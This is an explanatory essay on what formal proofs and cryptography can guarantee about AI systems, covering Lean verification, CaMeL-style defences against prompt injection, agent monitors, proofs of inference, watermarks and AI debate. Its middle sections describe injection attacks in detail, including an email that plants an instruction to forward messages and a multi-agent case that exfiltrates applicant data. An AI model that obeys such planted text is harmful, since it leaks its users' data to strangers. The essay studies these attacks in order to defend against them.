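Even a perfect checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes the statement. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the faulty version, but they might miss a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

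The Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines to state once Mathlib has defined the zeta function, but other theorems need far more. The company Axiom's AI has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the statement alone relies on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions. The mathematician who wrote the Xena post had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper.

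A formal proof may also differ from the written argument that people read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal theorem is then true, but the written version may still contain errors.

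### Programs that come with a proof

The same method works for software. A person writes a specification, a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. The program then runs without the model, so the model's opacity and randomness no longer matter.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. Donaldson reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for every line of code. When the developers added one new feature, verifying the system again took about a person-year.

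Language models are making this work take much less effort. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave models 423 specifications in Lean and let them search Mathlib and revise their answers after a failure. In results from May 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with at most 50 model calls per task. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Yao concluded that measuring further progress would require harder tasks taken from modern code. Con-leche, a proof checker for Lean, is an early example of verified code in real use. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel, which has not been verified.

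However good the checker is, a proof doesn't make a program safe if the specification is wrong. Suppose a bank asks for a program that transfers money, and specifies that after a transfer of x dollars the sender has x dollars less and the recipient x dollars more. A model writes the program and proves that it does this for every number x. A thief then "sends" a stranger −$100. The thief's balance goes up by $100 and the stranger's goes down by $100, as the specification requires. The bank should also have specified that x must be positive, that the sender must have enough money and that only the sender can start the transfer.

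### An assistant that reads email

Models increasingly act as agents that send messages, search databases or spend money. An agent that reads its owner's email also reads messages from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger writes something like "forward all messages to this address", and the model obeys it as if it came from the owner. Willison notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to train or instruct a model to ignore such text. A detector that catches 99% of attacks doesn't solve the problem, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

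In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL that puts the protection outside the model. Suppose a user writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting." One model receives only this request, not the email, and writes a plan as a short program. An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with its origin.

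| Step of the plan | Who or what carries it out | Label on the result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Email tool | Untrusted | Always allowed |
| Find Bob's address in the email | A second model, which has no tools | Untrusted, because it comes from the email | The result must be an email address |
| Send the reminder to that address | Email tool | None | Allowed only if the user trusts the recipient; otherwise the interpreter asks the user |

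Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to mallory@example.com. The first model never reads the email, so the plan does not change. The second model may follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, so at most it can return Mallory's address instead of Bob's. An earlier two-model design by Willison would then have sent the reminder to Mallory. CaMeL's interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted email, and the address is not one the user trusts, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything.

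Requiring the second model to return an email address constrains only the form of its answer. Developers can enforce this requirement with constrained decoding, in which the sampling program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest before drawing each token. This guarantees that a finished answer fits the format, for any prompt and any weights. The model can still return Mallory's address instead of Bob's, because both fit the format.

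### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee precisely, in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only actions that its plan provides for, and that the plan depends only on the user's words and other trusted information. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if Bob has cancelled, do nothing", an email can affect which branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The second is that every use of a tool obeys the rules about its data. The guarantee holds whatever the adversary writes in the emails, and however well or badly either model resists manipulation. It doesn't cover whether the plan is sensible or the data is true.

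The first version of CaMeL had no proof that its labels catch every leak, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps. In a simplified version of one of its examples, a plan first sets a variable called "rich" to yes, then changes it to no only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. It then lets a later step email someone if "rich" is still yes, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the plan in CaMeL, so this leak occurs only if the plan happens to work this way.

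Switching on CaMeL's rules also halved the number of tasks it completed from a standard banking set. Users have to write and maintain the rules, and Willison worries that people who must constantly approve actions will start approving everything.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that it has a property called noninterference. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider has the same probability of seeing any given result in both, apart from what they could learn from whether the program finishes. With that exception, the advantage in the diary game is zero for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. An agent built this way completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem guarantees that labels follow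 the data, but not that the rules based on those labels are strict enough. A program may also deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted.

Guaranteeing each agent separately does not guarantee a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each used CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and a third instructed the other two. The researchers asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The third agent treated the summary as untrusted, but then copied it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and added an email to the outside address to its plan.

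To solve this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. CaMeL's original guarantee was true but, like that of CBC encryption, did not cover a situation that arises in practice.

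*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any of it runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the disconnection step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT lists the possible paths through the plan and searches for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model, which revises the plan. The method allows for loops that repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

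### How far rules for agents have got

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers a common definition for systems that limit what agents may do. The definition uses a game like those in cryptography, and the game specifies whether the attacker can see the weights, add text to the training data or insert text that the model reads when it answers. The attacker wins by causing a result that violates a stated condition. Villa and colleagues proved that designers can split this condition into parts, satisfy each part with a separate module and combine the modules. They also proved that current ways of keeping training data secret from a model's users conflict with answering those users fully, so they recommend removing private data before training or limiting who may use the model.

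Dantas and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no method with all five properties a user would want: never approving an unsafe plan, approving every safe one, coping with large tasks, using rules that keep their intended meaning, and letting the agent finish its work. The most mature methods check actions as the agent takes them, but they cover only single steps or short sequences. One such monitor reduced the unsafe actions of household agents by 65%.

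The survey's most worrying results, mentioned earlier, concern faulty translations into formal rules and agents that rarely finished a task safely even though a monitor blocked nearly all their unsafe actions. The second result shows that a guarantee about actions is not enough, because an agent can avoid every forbidden action and still achieve nothing or reach a bad outcome through a series of permitted ones. But Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies of narrow tasks. The exact figures are likely to change, and the models in those studies may already be out of date.

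### Answers that no program can check

A checker needs an exact definition of a good result, and many of the tasks people give language models have none. Villa and colleagues write that, for a general-purpose assistant, neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined as an algorithm. If a user asks, "What is my next meeting?", the answer "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. If a user asks whether to accept a job offer, a program can confirm that the salary in the answer matches the one in the offer letter, but not that the advice is good. How the job turns out would not settle that either, because good advice can turn out badly.

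Persuasion can also get around a guarantee about actions. Suppose a user asks a CaMeL assistant to summarise an email that falsely claims to come from their builder and gives a new bank account for payments. The assistant writes an accurate summary and takes no other action. The user believes the email and tells the assistant to pay the new account. Because the user gave this instruction, the assistant can make the payment without violating control-flow integrity. If a rule requires the user to approve the new account, they will probably approve it.

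## What can cryptographic tools certify about a language model?

A person who uses a chatbot over the internet receives only text, so they can't tell whether the company ran the model it advertises or a cheaper one. Someone who comes across the text later can't tell whether a model wrote it. Cryptographic tools can help answer both questions, in some cases with guarantees close to those of a cipher. Cryptographers can also prove that the text is correct, but only for certain tasks.

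### Proving which model ran

The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint computed with a hash function. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, so the company cannot quietly change the weights later. With each reply it sends a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. The user can check this proof without having the weights.

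Most of a model's computation is adding up products of weights and inputs, so the proof has to confirm enormous sums. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without redoing the addition. For example, when x and y are each 0 or 1, f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 1 has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. If a dishonest prover claims that the total is 12, the verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8x + 2. The verifier then picks a random x, say 1,000. The false formula gives 8,002 and the correct one gives 7,002, so the prover must now defend a false sum over y alone. Once no variables are left, the verifier detects the lie by comparing the prover's claim with the value of f at a single random point.

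Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick that point. A sum of a trillion terms takes 40 rounds, one for each variable. If the formulas are quadratic and the verifier picks from a finite number system with 2¹²⁴ elements, the chance of escaping is at most 40 × 2/2¹²⁴, which is less than 2⁻¹¹⁷. The last step needs a value that depends on the weights, so the prover supplies that value, along with evidence that it fits the commitment. The two sides don't need to exchange messages live, because the prover can compute each "random" pick by hashing everything it has sent so far.

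The prover's messages could still leak information about the weights. A proof is zero-knowledge if a program without access to the weights could produce messages that no feasible test can distinguish from the real ones. The user then learns nothing from the messages except that the claim is true. Provers achieve this by mixing random numbers into their messages.

*DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Systems released in November 2026 are far faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models whose weights are public. The table gives figures for one graphics chip, taken from *Sable* and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype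 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Proving cost, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
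| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The two cost figures use different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents at public prices.

Sable's guarantee has all four parts of a cryptographic one. The property is that the committed weights produced exactly this reply to this prompt. The adversary is a dishonest company that may use any strategy. The bound is 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a company that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of succeeding. The grounds are a proof that treats the hash function as if it were random. FlashProve's designers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

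The properties also differ in ways a user could easily miss. Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a company cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops, but it would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

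Both systems replace the model with a version that computes in whole numbers, because proofs about ordinary floating-point arithmetic take much longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimates that proving the main multiplications for one token in one layer of a 14-billion-weight model would take 34 hours with floating-point numbers. With whole numbers it took 95 seconds. The proof is about the whole-number version, so a company that wants to prove its replies has to serve that version to its users. It can behave differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable next token as the original at only 86% of positions, although whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests.

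### Cheaper checks

A checker who has the weights can run the model again, but must allow for small rounding differences between honest runs. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and accepts a rerun whose values are close enough. In its tests it caught every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest company can still write any text it likes, run the right model over it afterwards and submit matching fingerprints. *DiFR* closes this gap by fixing the random number generator's starting state in advance, so that an honest company and the checker should nearly always draw the same tokens.

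The tolerance may one day become unnecessary. *Hawkeye* (2026) uses ordinary processors to reproduce how certain Nvidia chips round when they multiply matrices, though it does not yet cover attention.

Other methods don't require a full rerun. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the company commits to every internal value of a run. The checker then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and recalculates each value on a path from the values that feed into it. The company can produce the proof in milliseconds, but the method is mainly meant to detect a model that behaves very differently from the advertised one. The argument that it is secure relies partly on experiments in which known ways of cheating failed, and the values shown to the checker reveal some information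 about the weights.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a few test tokens in an encrypted prompt. The company running the model processes the prompt without being able to read it, and the user compares the scores for the test tokens with scores calculated in advance. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while a model given one extra training step differed by at least 471. A threshold between 15 and 20 therefore tolerates rounding differences and still detects the changed model. However, a company that skips one random token in a 100-token prompt with three test tokens will pass 97% of the time. The method also requires running the model on encrypted text, which is itself slow.

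*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves only a random sample of its computation, allowing for rounding error in each operation. If at least half of the computation, measured by the work it takes, is faulty, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the faults is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A company that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing even once. That bound is small enough for cryptography, but the guaranteed property is weak because, with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and always pass. Lowering the threshold for faulty computation from a half to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

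Even the strongest of these proofs can't show that a reply is true. If the advertised model invents somebody's birthday, the company can still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the reply came from that model.

### Marking text with a secret key

A watermark is a hidden signal that shows where a text came from. Anchuri and colleagues note that it usually identifies text as machine-written rather than proving that a particular model ran correctly. The signal can be hidden in the random choices a model makes as it writes. Suppose a model assigns "large" and "big" a probability of 50% each. The sampling routine draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "large" if the number is below 0.5 and "big" otherwise. In a watermarked model, the number comes from a keyed function whose results look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the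 words match. If a text contains 128 such choices, the chance that an unrelated text matches all of them is 2⁻¹²⁸.

In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved that nobody without the key can detect a suitably designed watermark. They define undetectability through a game much like the one for encryption. An adversary sends as many prompts as they like to a model that is either watermarked or ordinary, then guesses which it is. If the numbers from the keyed function were truly random, the two models would write each text with exactly the same probability. An adversary who could tell the models apart could therefore tell the keyed function from a random one, which would contradict the assumption behind everyday encryption. The watermark also can't noticeably lower the quality of the text, because that would make it detectable.

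The keyed numbers must not repeat. If they depended only on a word's position, the model would always give the same answer to the same question, and an observer would soon notice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's model therefore writes the start of each answer with ordinary randomness and feeds that text into the keyed function, so that each answer gets fresh numbers.

This kind of watermark requires enough randomness in the model's choice of tokens. When one token has a probability of 97%, the choice has only about a fifth as much randomness as a coin toss, so it takes around 660 such choices to match 128 coin tosses. A model that always writes the most probable token makes no random choices, so this method cannot mark its text.

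Editing can damage the signal, but some damage is easy to recover from. If an editor reverses 200 of a text's 1,000 free choices, the other 800 still match the key, and an unrelated text would match that many with probability below 2⁻²⁷⁰. The opening stretch is the most vulnerable part, because changing it changes every number calculated from it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir guarantee detection only if a long enough passage survives unaltered. In 2024 Christ and Gunn designed a watermark that survives a fixed share of random substitutions and deletions and is still undetectable, under further hardness assumptions.

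In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can make small random changes to a text and can tell whether its quality has dropped. The attacker keeps changing the text and undoes every change that makes it worse, until little of the original wording is left. The theorem assumes that such changes can eventually lead from one good text to almost any other. A watermark can still give strong evidence that a text came from a model, but its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

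Only people who hold the key can check a text for a secret-key watermark, and they could also use the key to mark texts the model never wrote. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues solved this problem in 2023 by hiding a digital signature in the text. The model writes an opening block, and the developer signs it with a private key. The model then writes one more block for each bit of the signature. It draws a candidate block, hashes it to one bit, and draws again if the bit is wrong, so each block takes two attempts on average. Anyone with the developer's public key can recover the bits and check the signature, but producing a new signature requires the private key. People who don't have the public key can't tell the text from ordinary output.

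With blocks of 20 characters, a 300-bit signature would fill about 1,000 words. The scheme uses error correction for passages where the model has too little choice to produce the right bit, but changing even one character of the signed block invalidates its signature. A valid signature proves that the developer signed the opening block, but not that the model wrote everything after it. Because the hash function is public, someone could copy the signed block and write a new continuation that contains the same bits.

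### Answers that come with a proof

The patient in Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's example wanted to know whether a particular diagnosis was correct, and neither a proof of inference nor a watermark can establish that. In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which must prove to a simple verifier that each answer is correct.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the model must answer 6 and also supply two multipliers, such as −1 and 3:

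(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, regardless of the model's weights or who chose the question.

The researchers trained a transformer with about 6 million weights on numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it gave the right greatest common divisor for 99.8% of questions. When they trained it on examples of correct proofs, it convinced the verifier about 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the success rate to about 78%. Training instead on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, raised the rate to about 96%.

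An adversary might find many questions for which the model has no valid proof, but the user will then get no answer rather than a wrong one. A model that writes proofs in Lean works the same way.

Like any checker, the verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. For a diagnosis, it could check that the model followed a written rule, but not that the rule was right for the patient.

### A weak judge and a strong prover

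A greatest common divisor has a short certificate, but for some other claims a judge can get the same confidence by asking questions. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind judge that one of two pens is red and the other green, though they look identical to her. She puts the pens behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours can always answer correctly. If the pens are the same colour, even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and if the test is repeated 68 times, the chance of guessing right every time is 2⁻⁶⁸.

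This is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. The bound here needs no hardness assumption, but the judge must keep her coin tosses secret. In 1990 Adi Shamir used sumcheck to show that such a judge, with little computing power of her own, can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. The guarantee holds against every dishonest prover, but an honest prover may need an infeasible amount of time to find the answer and prove it.

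A second prover can make the judge's work easier. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for two companies that run the same model and report different results. The judge asks both for a fingerprint of the computation's state at the halfway point. If the fingerprints agree, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The judge keeps halving the remaining part in this way. For a computation with a trillion steps, 40 questions leave a single step, which she carries out herself. The method assumes that at least one company is honest. It also needs exact arithmetic, because two honest companies whose chips round differently would disagree too.

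Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems could debate questions of judgement in a similar way. One system defends an answer, the other attacks its weakest point, and a person decides only the small question on which they still disagree. In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proved that a debate can lead to the right answer even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the honest side can carry out the whole argument in a feasible time and that the judge is reliable on single steps.

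But a dishonest debater may present a long argument for a conclusion that the honest side knows is wrong, with a mistake that neither side can find. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of naming the false one. Their proof that honesty is the better strategy in this version assumes that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion.

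Debate has helped human judges in practice. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Seeing the debates raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but they still got about one question in eight wrong.

The theorems do not remove these errors, because they take the judge's decision on a single step as given, and a dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards a step that people misjudge. When a user asks whether to accept a job offer, a theorem about debate can at best guarantee the answer the judge would reach after considering every argument, and that answer may still be bad advice.
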